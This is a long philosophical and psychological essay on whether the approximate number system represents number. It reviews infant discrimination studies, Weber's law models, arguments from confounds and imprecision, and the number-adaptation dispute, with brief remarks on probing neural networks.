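# Do analog magnitude systems represent number? The debate about the number sense and its application to neural networks

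## The approximate number system and the question of what it represents

The approximate number system (ANS) is the capacity to estimate and compare the number of items in collections without counting them. Psychologists also call it the number sense, or the analog magnitude system for number. Human infants and many other animals have it, and adults rely on it when they see dots too briefly to count them. Its accuracy depends on the ratio between the two numbers being compared, so it distinguishes ten things from twenty easily but ten from eleven poorly. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what the ANS represents. It may represent number itself, which people later learn to name with words like "eight". It may instead represent some substitute for number, or only quantities such as area and density, which usually increase with the number of things. A parallel question arises for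 artificial neural networks, because some image networks and language models have internal states that vary with number in a similar way, but little published work connects the two literatures.

One experimental result illustrates most of the difficulty in saying what the approximate number system represents. Six-month-olds who have grown bored of looking at eight dots regain interest when shown sixteen, but not when shown twelve. This is odd if the infants represented the number eight and noticed that sixteen was a different number, which is the natural description, because twelve is a different number too. If they represented something else, it is not obvious what sixteen dots would fail to match but twelve would match well enough.

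### The infant experiments

Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, showed sixteen infants a series of cards with black dots. Half the infants saw eight dots on every card and half saw sixteen. This habituation phase ended when an infant's looking time had dropped by half or after fourteen cards. Each infant then saw six test cards, alternating between eight dots and sixteen. Twelve of the sixteen infants looked longer at the new number. The average looking times were 6.2 seconds for the new number and 4.7 for the old, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Another sixteen infants, tested with eight and twelve dots, showed no difference in looking time.

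Cards with more dots usually have more ink, more outline and tighter packing, so Xu and Spelke controlled some of these variables during habituation and others at test. During habituation the eight-dot cards had bigger dots, which kept the total dot area about equal for both groups of infants, while density differed. On the test cards density and dot size were equal, and the sixteen-dot cards had twice the total area. An infant who cared only about density would have no reason to prefer either test card, because both were equally far from the density it had got used to. An infant who cared only about total area might well prefer one of the test cards, but it would prefer the same card whichever number it had seen before, so its preference would not depend on which number was new.

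*Core systems of number* (Feigenson, Dehaene and Spelke, 2004) reports later experiments in which six-month-olds also told 16 dots from 32, but not 16 from 24. They failed on 16 and 24 even though those numbers differ by eight, the same difference that was enough for them to tell 8 from 16.

Number discrimination becomes more precise with age. Lipton and Spelke (2003), in *Origins of Number Sense*, played infants sequences of bells, chirps and buzzes, and timed how long they turned toward the loudspeaker. Six-month-olds distinguished 8 sounds from 16 but not from 12, the same limits as with dots. At nine months, thirteen of sixteen infants responded to the change between 8 and 12. Xu and Arriaga (2007), in *Number discrimination in 10-month-old infants*, found that ten-month-olds could distinguish 8 dots from 12 but not from 10. Wood and Spelke (2005), in *Infants' enumeration of actions*,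 found a similar improvement with actions. When a puppet jumped four or six times, nine-month-olds noticed the change but six-month-olds did not. Wang and Feigenson (2020) tested 128 four-month-olds and found that they needed a fourfold change. Hyde and Spelke (2010) put the limit at 3:4 for preschool children and 7:8 for adults.

The agreement across dots, sounds and jumps is the best reason to think that one system handles all three. The individual numbers are less trustworthy, since most come from groups of sixteen. Smyth and Ansari (2020), in *Do infants have a sense of numerosity?*, applied a p-curve analysis to the published infant results. This method examines the distribution of significant p-values, because a real effect tends to produce more values far below the significance threshold than just under it. They found evidence that infants discriminate both small and large numbers,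 but the evidence for large numbers was less robust and came from less powerful studies, and they called for replications.

### Weber's law

The dependence on ratio is an instance of Weber's law, under which the smallest difference an observer can detect grows in proportion to the magnitudes being compared. Burr (2026), in *Is number a primary perceptual attribute?*, counts the law among the general principles of sensory systems, at least over a limited range. The Weber fraction *w* measures an observer's precision. It is roughly how much bigger the larger number must be, relative to the smaller, for the observer to choose correctly three times in four.

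A standard measure of how well an observer with a given *w* can tell *n*₁ from *n*₂ is

*d* = |*n*₁ − *n*₂| / (*w* × √(*n*₁² + *n*₂²))

When *d* is zero, the observer is guessing and is right 50% of the time. As *d* rises, the share of correct answers climbs toward 100%, following the area under the normal curve to the left of *d*.

If *w* = 0.2, comparing 8 with 10 gives a numerator of 2 and a denominator of 0.2 × √(64 + 100), or about 2.56. So *d* is about 0.78, which means roughly 78% correct. For 10 against 12, the difference is still 2, but *d* falls to about 0.64 and accuracy to about 74%. For 5 against 10 and 10 against 20, *d* is about 2.24 both times, or 99% correct, even though the difference doubles. This is because dividing the numerator and denominator by *n*₁ leaves an expression that depends only on *w* and the ratio *n*₂/*n*₁.

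Halberda, Mazzocco and Feigenson (2008), in *Individual differences in non-verbal number acuity correlate with maths achievement*, fitted a curve built on this formula to the answers of 64 fourteen-year-olds. Each teenager saw a mix of blue and yellow dots for a fifth of a second and had to say which colour had more dots. The Weber fractions ran from 0.119 to 0.567, a wide spread for healthy children of one age, and those with lower fractions had tended to score higher on school mathematics tests since kindergarten. For adults, Halberda and colleagues give an average of about 0.11, fine enough to distinguish quantities in a ratio of 9:10. Dehaene (2007), in *Symbols and quantities in parietal cortex*, gives 0.15 to 0.20, so the value in the worked example is somewhat coarse for an adult but not unreasonable.

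The formula contains no cut-off, so any two different numbers yield a *d* above zero, however small. The finding that six-month-olds "cannot tell 8 from 12" therefore means only that a looking-time measure with sixteen infants did not reveal that they can. Lipton and Spelke found that ten of sixteen nine-month-olds leaned toward the new number when the choice was 8 or 10 sounds. Because this result did not differ reliably from the result at 8 and 12, they allow that some infants of that age may be sensitive to the smaller change. Likewise, the six-month-olds who seemed indifferent to twelve dots may have registered a difference too faint to show in where they looked.

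### Two models of the code, and some neurons

Two models of the underlying code produce this behaviour. Both place each number on an internal scale, which psychologists call the mental number line, and both add noise, so eight dots produce a slightly different value each time.

In the linear model, the noisy values for *n* dots average *n* and have a spread of *w* × *n*, so the values for 16 dots vary twice as widely as those for 8. When an observer compares two collections, the difference between the two noisy values averages *n*₂ − *n*₁. The spread of this difference is *w* × √(*n*₁² + *n*₂²), because the variances of independent noise add. Dividing the average by the spread gives the formula for *d*.

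In the logarithmic model, the average value is the logarithm of *n*, and the noise has the same spread *w* for every number. Discriminability depends on the ratio of two numbers because of how the averages are spaced. Consecutive numbers get closer together as they increase, and the step from 5 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 20. The corresponding measure is log(*n*₂/*n*₁) divided by *w* × √2, with natural logarithms.

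The logarithmic and linear models are very hard to tell apart from people's behavior. With *w* = 0.2 again, the logarithmic model gives 0.79 for 8 against 10, and the linear model gives 0.78. For 10 against 12, both give 0.64. The models differ more on easy pairs (for 5 against 10, the logarithmic model gives 2.45 and the linear model 2.24), but there both predict that an observer is right about 99% of the time, and a slightly different *w* would remove much of the difference. Dehaene works through both models and concludes that they differ only in small asymmetries of the response curves, and that one may use whichever has the easier mathematics to predict errors.

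Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller trained macaques to judge whether two sets of dots, shown one after the other, matched in number. In the prefrontal cortex, and later in the intraparietal sulcus (a fold toward the back of the brain), they found neurons that fire most for one number and less for its neighbours. A neuron that prefers four, for example, also responds somewhat to three and five. The curves of firing rate are lopsided when plotted against number, but symmetrical and constant in width when plotted against its logarithm. In *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law*, Dehaene took this to resolve the old debate in favour of a logarithmic number line. Nieder and Katharina Merten later extended the range to 30 dots and found fewer neurons for larger numbers, which the logarithmic model also predicts.

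The psychologist Randy Gallistel is not persuaded. He argues that a neuron acting as an ideal detector would show the same lopsided curve if it read a linear scale whose noise grows with number. Dehaene replies that this puts another layer of representation behind the neurons, with nothing to stop a further layer behind that one. His reply seems right as a point about economy, but it does not identify an observation that the linear model would have to predict incorrectly.

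Burr cites recordings by Pooja Viswanathan and Nieder that found number-selective neurons in monkeys that had not been trained on number. There is also more than one kind of number cell. In an early model by Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, a map first marks where objects are, whatever their size. Other cells then add up the activity on the map, and a last group of detectors responds to particular totals. On this model, the cells that add up the activity should fire steadily more, or steadily less, as number grows, without preferring any number in the middle of the range. Jamie Roitman, Elizabeth Brannon and Michael Platt have reported cells that behave this way in a neighbouring region. So a brain may encode number in a firing rate that rises with the count, in which cells fire most, or in both.

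### Very few things, and very many

Other systems besides the ANS also respond to how many things there are. Infants can keep exact track of up to about three objects, and monkeys and adult humans can track about four. Feigenson and colleagues describe an experiment in which infants of ten and twelve months watched somebody hide crackers in two buckets and then chose a bucket. They chose the larger amount when the numbers were 1 and 2, or 2 and 3. With 2 and 4, 3 and 6, and even 1 and 4, they chose at random. The ANS should easily distinguish a ratio of 1:4 at that age, so the infants must have relied on another system, which fails when a bucket holds more than three crackers. Conversely, infants who distinguish 8 dots from 16 do not distinguish 1 from 2, or 2 from 4, under equally strict controls. Whether adults use a separate system for very small numbers is less certain, because an approximate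 system would make few mistakes with those numbers anyway.

Dots can also be so close together that people see a texture instead of single items. Burr reports that the smallest detectable difference then grows with the square root of the number, so four times as many dots require twice the difference, rather than the four times that Weber's law predicts. In adults, this change happens at about 2.3 dots per square degree of visual angle in the centre of gaze, and at about 0.5 well out to the side. Xu and Spelke's test cards had about 0.04 dots per square degree when seen from 60 centimetres. Infants' thresholds might differ, but the margin is so large that the infants were unlikely to be responding to texture.

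### Content, vehicle and format

All of this describes how the system behaves and what its code may look like, but not what the code represents. A state's content is what it represents, which determines when the state is accurate. An analog clock with its hands at a quarter past three and a digital clock showing 3:15 have the same content, in the sense that both are accurate if it is 3:15 and inaccurate if it is not. The vehicle is the physical state that carries the content, which is the angle of the hands in one clock and the pattern of lit segments in the other. Format is how the vehicle encodes the content. The first clock's format is analog because the angle increases steadily with the time, while the second clock's segments spell out a string of digits.

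Philosophers often divide content further into reference, which is what a representation picks out, and mode of presentation, which is how it does so. The two clocks pick out the same time but present it differently. A clock and a dial thermometer, conversely, have similar formats but represent different things.

In *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*, Clarke and Beck use the clock comparison to argue that the ANS and the number concepts children learn later could both refer to number but present it differently. Their opponents think the two differ in what they refer to. The comparison does not settle who is right, but it shows that a difference in format does not by itself imply a difference in reference. It also makes the logarithmic number line less striking. If the brain stores eight as a value near log 8, it does not follow that the brain represents a logarithm. Dehaene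 makes the same point with computers, which store numbers in binary, though no one concludes from this that they compute 1 + 1 as ten.

The same vocabulary applies to artificial neural networks. A network passes its input through layers of simple units, each of which produces a number called its activation. An activation vector lists the activations of one layer for one input. It is a vehicle, like the firing rates of a group of neurons. A vector of a thousand activations is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction is a straight path through that space. A point's position along a direction is a weighted sum of its activations. A direction is a magnitude direction if inputs with larger numbers lie further along it, often with logarithmic spacing.

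A probe is a simple model, often just a weighted sum of this kind, that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that quantity. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change the activations and observe whether the output changes. Even a successful intervention can leave it unclear what the network represents. For example, a network might track only the total area of the dots in a set of pictures where area and number always rise together. A probe trained to report number would do very well on these pictures, and changing the activations along the probe's direction could shift the network's answers about "how many".

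### The candidates

Proposals about what the ANS represents range from no numbers at all to the real numbers. Clarke and Beck discuss most of these proposals, but they also defend a position in the debate.

- Continuous quantities, such as area, density and the size of the region that the dots occupy, alone or in combination. Titia Gebuis, Tali Leibovich and their colleagues doubt that experiments have excluded this, although they have to reckon with studies that match sounds to dots, join dots with lines, or adapt observers to large numbers.
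- "Quanticals", a word that Rafael Núñez coined for quantity-related capacities that lack the exactness Núñez requires of anything numerical.
- Numerosities. Many psychologists use the word without defining it. For Dehaene it means the cardinal property of a set, which is hard to distinguish from its number; other writers seem to intend something that falls short of number.
- Pure magnitudes, quantities that the Greek theory of ratios leaves unspecified as discrete or continuous. Tyler Burge proposed them, and Stefan Buijsman agrees. Clarke and Beck object that this leaves out how number depends on what counts as one item.
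- Natural numbers: 1, 2, 3 and so on. Brian Ball defends this view. Susan Carey rejects it, while sometimes describing the ANS as representing cardinal numbers.
- Natural numbers together with ratios between them, such as 3.5. This is Clarke and Beck's own position.
- Real numbers, including irrational ones such as √2, which Gallistel and Rochel Gelman defend.

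## Number or area, density and size: the argument from confounds

Most of these candidates presuppose that the ANS responds to how many things there are. Gebuis and colleagues argued against this assumption in a 2016 review, as did Leibovich and colleagues in 2017. Clarke and Beck reconstruct the case as two arguments. One starts from biases in people's judgments of number, and the other from the fact that nobody can change the number of dots in a display without changing something else.

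### Biased judgments

People are quicker to say which of two numerals stands for the larger number when that numeral is also printed larger, and slower and less accurate when it is printed smaller. Psychologists call this a congruency effect, because performance depends on whether an irrelevant quantity agrees with the relevant one. Dots produce congruency effects too. Gebuis and Bert Reynvoet flashed dots on a screen and asked people to type how many they had seen. People gave higher estimates when the dots had a larger convex hull, the smallest convex outline that encloses them all. In other experiments, the diameter, density and brightness of the dots affected people's answers.

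The sceptics argue from these effects roughly as follows:

1. If people had a system that represents number, their judgments of number would depend on its output alone.
2. Irrelevant quantities, such as dot size and convex hull, influence those judgments.
3. So people have no system that represents number.

Gebuis and colleagues support the first premise by appealing to good design. They ask what use a system for telling which queue at passport control has fewer people would be if the size of those people could make it give the wrong answer.

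Clarke and Beck reply that the first premise would rule out too much. Judgments of duration shift with the size, brightness and length of what people see, yet psychologists do not conclude that nobody perceives duration. Number also biases judgments of area and density, in several experiments at least as strongly as area and density bias judgments of number. If bias showed that people do not represent number, it would equally show that they do not represent area or density. The sceptics could then not explain how people judge number, because their explanation relies on people representing area and density.

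Area could bias a system that represents number at several points. It might affect the system's input, or it might compete with number for control of the response, much as the word "red" printed in green ink slows people down when they name the ink's color. Clarke and Beck also suggest that the bias could be useful. Suppose an observer's estimates of twenty dots have a standard deviation of 4, and guesses based only on the usual relation between total area and number have a standard deviation of 6. If the two errors are independent, the best policy is to weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance. The guess from area then gets about 31% of the weight, and the combined estimate has a standard deviation of only 3.3. This observer will be more accurate than one who ignores area wherever area and number go together, but will show a congruency effect when an experimenter separates them.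 That answers the question about passport control, at least for an observer whose sense of number is imprecise.

Gebuis and colleagues object that the biases are not consistent. A larger total area usually raises people's estimates, but in one of Gebuis and Reynvoet's experiments it sometimes lowered them. Clarke and Beck answer that a sensible observer might treat the same cue differently in different contexts. This answer is a little too flexible, because it would fit almost any pattern of results until someone specifies which contexts matter. Their better answer is that people's judgments of number are generally reliable in these tasks, and a quantity that sometimes raises estimates and sometimes lowers them cannot by itself explain that reliability.

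Reynvoet has since taken a milder view of what the congruency experiments showed. In *Weighted numbers*, a commentary on Clarke and Beck, Marinova, Fedele and Reynvoet say that the experiments mainly contested the strong claim that people extract number directly and independently of every other quantity. They still hold that irrelevant quantities affect performance even when these carry no information about the answer. But they think their results are compatible with a system that combines several sources of information into an estimate of number, and they credit Clarke and Beck with a good argument for calling the outcome a representation of number. They also allow that the earlier papers may have caused the misunderstanding by denying that the ANS "genuinely" represents number. Since one of the original experimenters now reads the results this way, the first argument is much weaker.

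### No display differs only in number

The second argument does not depend on any particular bias. Total dot area is the number of dots multiplied by their average area, and number is also density multiplied by the area of the region that the dots occupy. An experimenter who doubles the number of dots therefore has to change at least one quantity in each of these equations. An example with ten dots shows the choices:

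| Display | Dots | Average dot area | Total dot area | Region | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 20 mm² | 200 mm² | 100 cm² | 0.1 per cm² |
| Doubled, same total area and region | 20 | 10 mm² | 200 mm² | 100 cm² | 0.2 per cm² |
| Doubled, same dot size and density | 20 | 20 mm² | 400 mm² | 200 cm² | 0.1 per cm² |

If total area stays fixed, the dots must shrink. If the dots stay the same size, total area must grow. The same constraint applies to the pictures that researchers use to test artificial networks. The sceptics conclude that success with such displays never shows what it seems to show:

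1. Two displays that differ in number also differ in at least one continuous quantity.
2. So whenever somebody tells two displays apart, sensitivity to continuous quantities could be the explanation.
3. An experiment is evidence that people represent number only if it excludes this explanation.
4. So no experiment is evidence that people represent number.

Clarke and Beck distinguish a strong version of this argument, on which the alternative cannot be ruled out, from a weak version, on which nobody has ruled it out yet. The strong version sets a standard that no science meets. One experiment rarely eliminates every rival explanation, so researchers compare how well each hypothesis accounts for many experiments together. Psychologists credit infants with representing causes and agents, although nobody can display a cause or an agent on its own. Yousif (2021) likewise argues that researchers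 hold the perception of number to a different standard than the perception of objects.

The weak version is more serious. Experimenters have long tried to control for confounds by holding total area constant on half the trials and dot size constant on the other half, so that no single confound gives the right answer on every trial. Gebuis, Leibovich and their colleagues reply that people might switch cues, choosing the display with smaller dots when total area is constant and the display with more total area when dot size is constant.

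Clarke and Beck accept that this is conceivable but object that it is ad hoc. A sceptic who picks one cue to explain one trial and another cue for the next has no theory of what people do. A theory would need either a principle that determines when people switch cues or a single function of the continuous quantities that predicts their answers across many experiments. Following such a principle would be hard for an observer who sees the dots for a fifth of a second. The observer would have to notice which quantity was the same in both displays, choose the rule for that case, and apply it, without any sense of which display had more dots.

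A single function looks more promising. An observer could divide total area by average dot area on every trial, which would always give the right answer because the result is the number of dots. But a sceptic who proposes this has described a way of working out number, and it is not clear that anything remains of the claim that the observer represents only area.

### The analogy with depth

Whether people work out number in some such way is a separate dispute. In direct models, such as Dehaene and Changeux's, the ANS first picks out individual items and then adds them up. Indirect models leave out the first step. Dakin, Morgan and their colleagues, for example, propose that vision estimates number from the fine and coarse detail in an image. Negen (2025), in *Number blindness in human vision*, describes a related controversy over whether vision estimates area and number first and divides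 to get density, or estimates area and density first and multiplies to get number.

Clarke and Beck argue that the ANS can represent number even if it calculates number from other quantities, as indirect models claim. They compare this to depth perception, in which people see depth even though the visual system works it out from several cues. These include the small differences between the images in the two eyes, the way nearer things shift more when the observer moves, and the focusing of the lens.

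Their reason for saying that people perceive depth is that depth gives one explanation where the cues would give many. A person may rely mainly on the differences between the eyes on one occasion and on movement on another. Both judgments are still about depth, and anyone who knows how far away the objects are can predict most such judgments without knowing which cue was used. Depth also explains why the system responds to these cues and not others, because all of them carry information about distance. Similarly, dot size, total area, density and convex hull have little in common except that each can help to indicate how many dots there are.

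The analogy shows that a system can represent number even if it calculates number from other things, but it does not show that the ANS is such a system. Depth belongs in the explanation of people's judgments because those judgments follow distance when the cues change, and we need the same kind of evidence for number. The best experiments are therefore ones where judgments of number change while the continuous quantities stay almost the same, or where the things compared have no continuous quantities in common.

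### Sounds, dumbbells and the odd one out

A sequence of sounds and an array of dots can have almost nothing in common except number. Véronique Izard and colleagues (2009) played newborn babies sequences with a fixed number of sounds, then showed them pictures with either the same number of items or a different number. How long the babies looked depended on whether the numbers matched. They could not have compared the sounds with the pictures by loudness or item size, because neither property was present in both. Hilary Barth and colleagues (2005) asked preschool children, who were too young to count reliably, which of two collections had more. The children did about as well comparing dots with tones as comparing red dots with blue ones, and in both cases their accuracy depended on the ratio between the two numbers. An earlier study by Barth found the same pattern in adults who had no time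 to count.

Barth's task is harder for a sceptic to explain than Izard's. A baby in Izard's task might associate "a lot" of sound with "a lot" to see without comparing the two on a common scale. But a child in Barth's task has to judge whether there are more tones than dots, which requires a common scale, and area and duration don't share one. The child could perhaps learn over many trials what counts as a lot of tones and a lot of dots, but it would be surprising if that worked as well as comparing dots with dots.

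Leibovich and colleagues call the cross-modal studies a very strong line of evidence for the ANS, though they question whether the ability is innate and suggest a general sense of magnitude instead. Gebuis and colleagues find the studies less convincing. They argue that if people had a representation of number that was independent of the senses, they should compare numbers across senses as well as within one, whereas some studies find that they do worse. Clarke and Beck reply that this is to be expected, because area and density usually help people compare dots with dots but not dots with tones.

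In the dumbbell experiments of 2009, Steven Franconeri and colleagues, and separately He and colleagues, showed people two arrays of shapes together with some thin lines. They asked people to say which array had more shapes and to ignore the lines. When a line joined two shapes into something like a dumbbell, people underestimated how many shapes there were. When Franconeri's group put a small gap in each line, most of the underestimation went away.

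The lines add ink to the display, so an observer who relied on total dark area should give a higher estimate, not a lower one. A display with small gaps in the lines has almost the same area, density and fine detail as one without gaps, but the gaps leave two dots as separate objects where an unbroken line would join them into one. This suggests that people respond to the number of separate objects, which is also relevant to what the ANS counts as one item. Clarke and Beck could find no sceptics who discussed these experiments.

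The effect appears even in the response of the pupils, which observers are unlikely to control deliberately. Burr describes an experiment by Elisa Castaldi and colleagues, who measured how much the pupils of sixteen observers changed in response to black and white dots. The response was greater for 24 dots than for 18, although the images had the same overall brightness, and it was smaller when lines joined the dots in pairs.

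A different kind of experiment measures which quantity people notice most readily. Marco Cicchini, Giovanni Anobile and Burr (2016) showed people three arrays of dots and asked them to pick the odd one out. Two of the arrays had 24 dots in a disk with a radius of 7.2 degrees of visual angle, and the third differed in area, density or both. If area and density each rise by 10%, the number of dots rises by 21%. If area rises by 10% and density falls by 9%, the number stays the same. A person who registered only area and density, separately, should find these two changes about equally easy to spot. But people were best when area and density rose or fell together, and worst when they changed in opposite directions and left number constant. Burr (2017), in *Evidence for a number sense*, concludes that number is the dimension people are most sensitive to.

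Yousif and Frank Keil objected in 2020 that the area people perceive differs from mathematically calculated area. When they used perceived area in the comparison, people were no longer more sensitive to number than to area. This weakens the claim that number is special among the things people see. It gives less support to the claim that people see only area, which Yousif and Keil do not make. Clarke and Beck report that Yousif and Keil agree that perceived area cannot fully explain estimates of number and that human vision can extract number, but question whether it does so directly.

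### The dispute over adaptation

For more than a decade, a visual illusion provided the most vivid evidence that people perceive number. In Burr and John Ross's 2008 demonstration, an observer stares at a central point for thirty seconds, with about 200 dots to the left and about 10 to the right. Two collections of about 30 dots each then replace them, and for a moment the one on the right looks much more numerous.

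Burr and Ross explained this as adaptation, the process that also makes a still scene seem to drift upward after somebody has watched a waterfall. Colour, motion and other basic visual properties produce aftereffects of this kind, and many vision scientists treat adaptation as a sign that vision registers a property directly. Burr and Ross therefore proposed that people see number in much the way they see colour. They reported that after people looked at 400 dots for thirty seconds, a collection of 100 looked as if it had 70% fewer. Later estimates of the reduction were lower, at up to about half. Burr and Ross varied the size of the dots in one experiment, and they used equal numbers of black and white dots on grey to keep brightness constant.

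They did not vary the region that the dots filled, so the displays with more dots were also denser. Frank Durgin objected in the same year that observers were adapting to density. Several later experiments tried to separate number from density. Kevin DeSimone and colleagues varied the size of the region and still found an effect of number. Roberto Arrighi and colleagues reported in 2014 that a fast sequence of tones makes a later set of flashes seem less numerous, and tones have no visual density. Clarke and Beck cited both results and used the tone result in their answer to the argument from confounds.

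Three years later Clarke argued, with Yousif and Brannon, that adaptation to number might not exist. Their paper, *Number adaptation* (Yousif, Clarke and Brannon, 2024), proposed the "old news" hypothesis. The visual system tends to filter out unchanging things, which is why a faint patch at the edge of vision can fade when someone stares straight ahead. If a new dot appears where an old one was, the system may treat it as the old dot and suppress it. The more old dots there were, the more new dots will fall near one. The new collection then looks less numerous because the observer sees fewer of its dots, not because the observer has adapted to number.

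Yousif and colleagues ran eight experiments, with twenty observers each, to test predictions that follow from the hypothesis but not from adaptation to number. When all the dots on one side and none on the other appeared exactly where old dots had been, people chose the side without overlap as more numerous 59% of the time. Swapping the colours of the dots weakened the aftereffect. Keeping the dots moving removed it, although roughly as many observers showed an effect in one direction as in the other. The researchers advise caution about this last result.

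Their most telling experiment tested the effect of looking at small numbers. "Old news" can only make a collection look smaller, but Burr and Ross had reported that looking at a few dots makes a later collection look larger. Yousif and colleagues first showed people a small number of dots on one side and a middling number (30) on the other, and then showed them two middling collections. People chose the side that had had few dots as having more dots 78% of the time, as adaptation to number predicts. But when they first saw only the small collection, it had no reliable effect, and they chose its side 54% of the time. When they first saw only the middling collection, they chose the opposite side 73% of the time, though on the standard theory looking at 30 dots should not change how 30 dots look.

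They also failed twice to find adaptation between sounds and sights, the second time after changing the procedure on the advice of the original experimenters.

Burr, Anobile and Arrighi (2024), in *Number adaptation*, a reply that appeared in the journal *Cognition* in 2025, do not deny that overlap might have a slight effect, but they think it is far too small to matter. If the smallest noticeable difference is one that people get right 75% of the time, then a preference of 59% corresponds to about a third of it. In their own experiment, people looked at 100 dots and then judged a collection of 50. The collection seemed to shrink by about 35%, or two noticeable differences, whether the dots overlapped completely, partly or not at all. Their replies on the other points were similar:

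- Looking at 6 dots made a collection of 12 seem about 16% more numerous. They suspect that Yousif and colleagues had packed their dots so tightly that people saw a texture.
- A change of colour reduces adaptation from 27% to 10%, but does not abolish it.
- Moving dots do produce adaptation.
- Eight studies with different lead authors found that sequences of sounds, flashes or taps change how numerous a later display seems. Arrighi is an author of most of the ones they cite, however, so these are not quite the independent confirmation that the number eight suggests.

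Durgin (2025) took neither side. *Refreshing The Conversation About Adaptation And Perceived Numerosity* reports new experiments that confirm the prediction about middling numbers. But Durgin doubts that the visual system suppresses particular dots, because adaptation builds up over time, and argues that most of the striking aftereffects come mainly from adaptation to density. Yousif, Clarke and Brannon then answered both replies in *Seven reasons to (still) doubt the existence of number adaptation*, whose title indicates that they had not changed their minds.

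Burr's group returned to the experiment with small numbers in *Adaptation acts directly on the sensory representation of numerosity* (Benedetto, Anobile and colleagues, 2026). Thirty people who did not know the purpose of the study looked at 6 dots, 24 dots or nothing for five seconds, and then compared a collection of 12 dots in the same place with a second collection elsewhere. With no adaptation, the 12 dots looked equal to 11.9. After 24 dots they looked equal to 9.9, and after 6 dots to 12.8. The increase after 6 dots is important because "old news" cannot explain it. It was only about 8%, half of what the group had reported before, but 24 of the 30 observers showed it.

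A small shift like this could come from a habit of answering "more" when in doubt. To test this, Benedetto and colleagues also asked people whether they were confident and timed their answers. People should be least confident and slowest when the two collections look the same to them. If adaptation changed only their answers, this point would stay where it was, but it moved with the judgments, for both small and large numbers. In an earlier experiment that Burr describes, the group biased people's answers by doubling the reward for one response, which shifted the judgments but not the point of least confidence.

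This is good evidence against "old news" and against a mere habit of response, but not against Durgin, because all the collections filled a circle of the same size. This made 6 dots less dense than 12 and 24 denser, so adaptation to density would push the judgments in the same directions. Burr relies on other results to argue against density, including the cross-modal ones that Yousif and colleagues could not reproduce. Burr also cites a 2025 study by Adriano and Velde in which illusory dots caused adaptation to real ones, although the two kinds of display shared no spatial frequencies. In the 2026 review, Burr sees no reasonable doubt that the number sense adapts, but the published record does not support so strong a claim while two groups disagree about whether the cross-modal effect exists. Yousif and colleagues have proposed that several laboratories test the effect together, with a preregistered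 plan and all raw data made public, which seems the best way to settle the matter.

### The case without adaptation

Both sides in this dispute think that people could perceive number even if they didn't adapt to it. Yousif and colleagues point out that people see whether one thing is to the left of another, and whether a shape is symmetrical, without any well-established adaptation to either. Burr says that Yousif and Clarke have since accepted that number is a primary perceptual quality, because people register it quickly and spontaneously and because joining dots with lines changes the number people perceive.

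If adaptation to number turned out not to exist, the answer to the argument from confounds could no longer use the experiments in which tones change how many flashes people see. It could still use Izard's experiments with newborns and Barth's with children, because matching and comparing across the senses do not involve adaptation. It could also use the experiments with dumbbells and the search for the odd one out. The dumbbell experiments matter most because they change judgments of number while barely changing the continuous quantities, and because more than one laboratory has found the main result.

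Researchers also used adaptation to show that people see number and do not merely judge it. Illusions can provide some of the evidence for this. Yousif and colleagues note that dots of one colour look more numerous than the same number of dots in mixed colours, and that rearranging dots can make one group seem larger than another. People still see the difference when they know that the numbers are equal, just as two lines in a familiar illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them. Recordings of brain activity are consistent with this. Burr cites studies in which the back of the brain responded to number more strongly than to density, and within 75 milliseconds, which leaves little time for a deliberate judgment.

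## Whether an imprecise state can represent an exact number

If the ANS responds to how many things there are, it may seem obvious that it represents numbers. But numbers are exact and the ANS is not, and many writers have concluded that it must represent something else. Clarke and Beck call this the argument from imprecision:

1. Numbers differ from each other by exact amounts. 23 is exactly one more than 22 and exactly one less than 24.
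2. The ANS does not register exact differences. When an observer sees 23 things, it does not reliably produce a different state from the one it produces for 22.
3. So the ANS does not represent numbers.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises. A person's weight is also an exact quantity, but someone can think of it as 240 pounds or as roughly what a professional American football player weighs. Both thoughts are about weight, though the second is less precise. Similarly, someone can think of the coins in a pocket as exactly six, about six, or several. The argument needs another premise to show that ANS states are not imprecise thoughts about number.

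### The missing premise

Clarke and Beck suspect that people who find the argument convincing are assuming that representing something requires sensitivity to its essential properties, the ones it could not lack and still be what it is. The strong form of this principle requires sensitivity to all of these properties, and the weak form requires sensitivity to only some.

The strong principle is false, although it would make the argument valid, because numbers are essentially exact. Water is essentially H₂O, yet people who know no chemistry can want a glass of water. Gold is essentially the element with atomic number 79, yet someone who can't tell gold from fool's gold can want a gold watch. These people have handled water and gold, or have learned the words from others who know more, and whether the ANS has anything comparable is a further question. Perception provides examples that don't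 involve words. Between any two distances there is always a third. Vision represents distance and motion even though its motion detectors cannot distinguish continuous movement from a series of small jumps, which is why a string of Christmas lights coming on in turn looks like one moving light.

The weak principle is more plausible, since something has to make a state represent one thing rather than another. But it does not require the essential property to be exactness, and the ANS seems to be sensitive to a different one. The number of things in a pile depends on what counts as one item, so the same pile can be one deck or 52 cards, while its weight is the same either way. In the dumbbell experiments, joining dots with lines lowered people's estimates, which suggests that ANS estimates also depend on what counts as one item. If so, the ANS meets the weak principle without being exact.

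A defender of the argument could look for a principle between the two, on which representing a thing requires sensitivity to whatever defines it. Exactness would then matter even though other essential properties might not. Clarke and Beck discuss this option in a note and connect it with the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. They object that it depends on a controversial theory of definitions and is plausible only for "canonical" ways of representing a thing, which pick it out by what defines it. The second objection seems to me stronger than it may first appear, because people often refer to numbers in other ways.

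Someone who wonders about the number of coins in a sealed jar refers to one exact number with no idea which number it is. But only a thinker who already has the concept of number can use the description "the number of coins in the jar", so the example does not show that an infant could refer to an exact number in a similar way.

The comparison with distance shows that a system can represent distance even though it confuses 80 centimetres with 81, but not that any state of the system represents 80 centimetres in particular. Likewise, the ANS might represent how many things there are without having a state that refers to the number seven.

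### Carey's two arguments

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey gives the most influential version of the argument. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), she argues that the ANS is too weak to represent the natural numbers, for two reasons.

The first argument is that the ANS misses small differences between large numbers. Carey writes that the difference between eight and nine "is not experienced at all", because observers cannot tell them apart. Halberda (2016) replies in *Epistemic Limitations and Precise Estimates in Analog Magnitude Representation* that this is a misunderstanding of Weber's law, which sets no ratio at which performance falls to chance. By the formula for *d*, an observer with a Weber fraction of 0.2 should choose correctly between 8 and 9 about 66% of the time, and an adult with the average fraction of 0.11 about 77% of the time.

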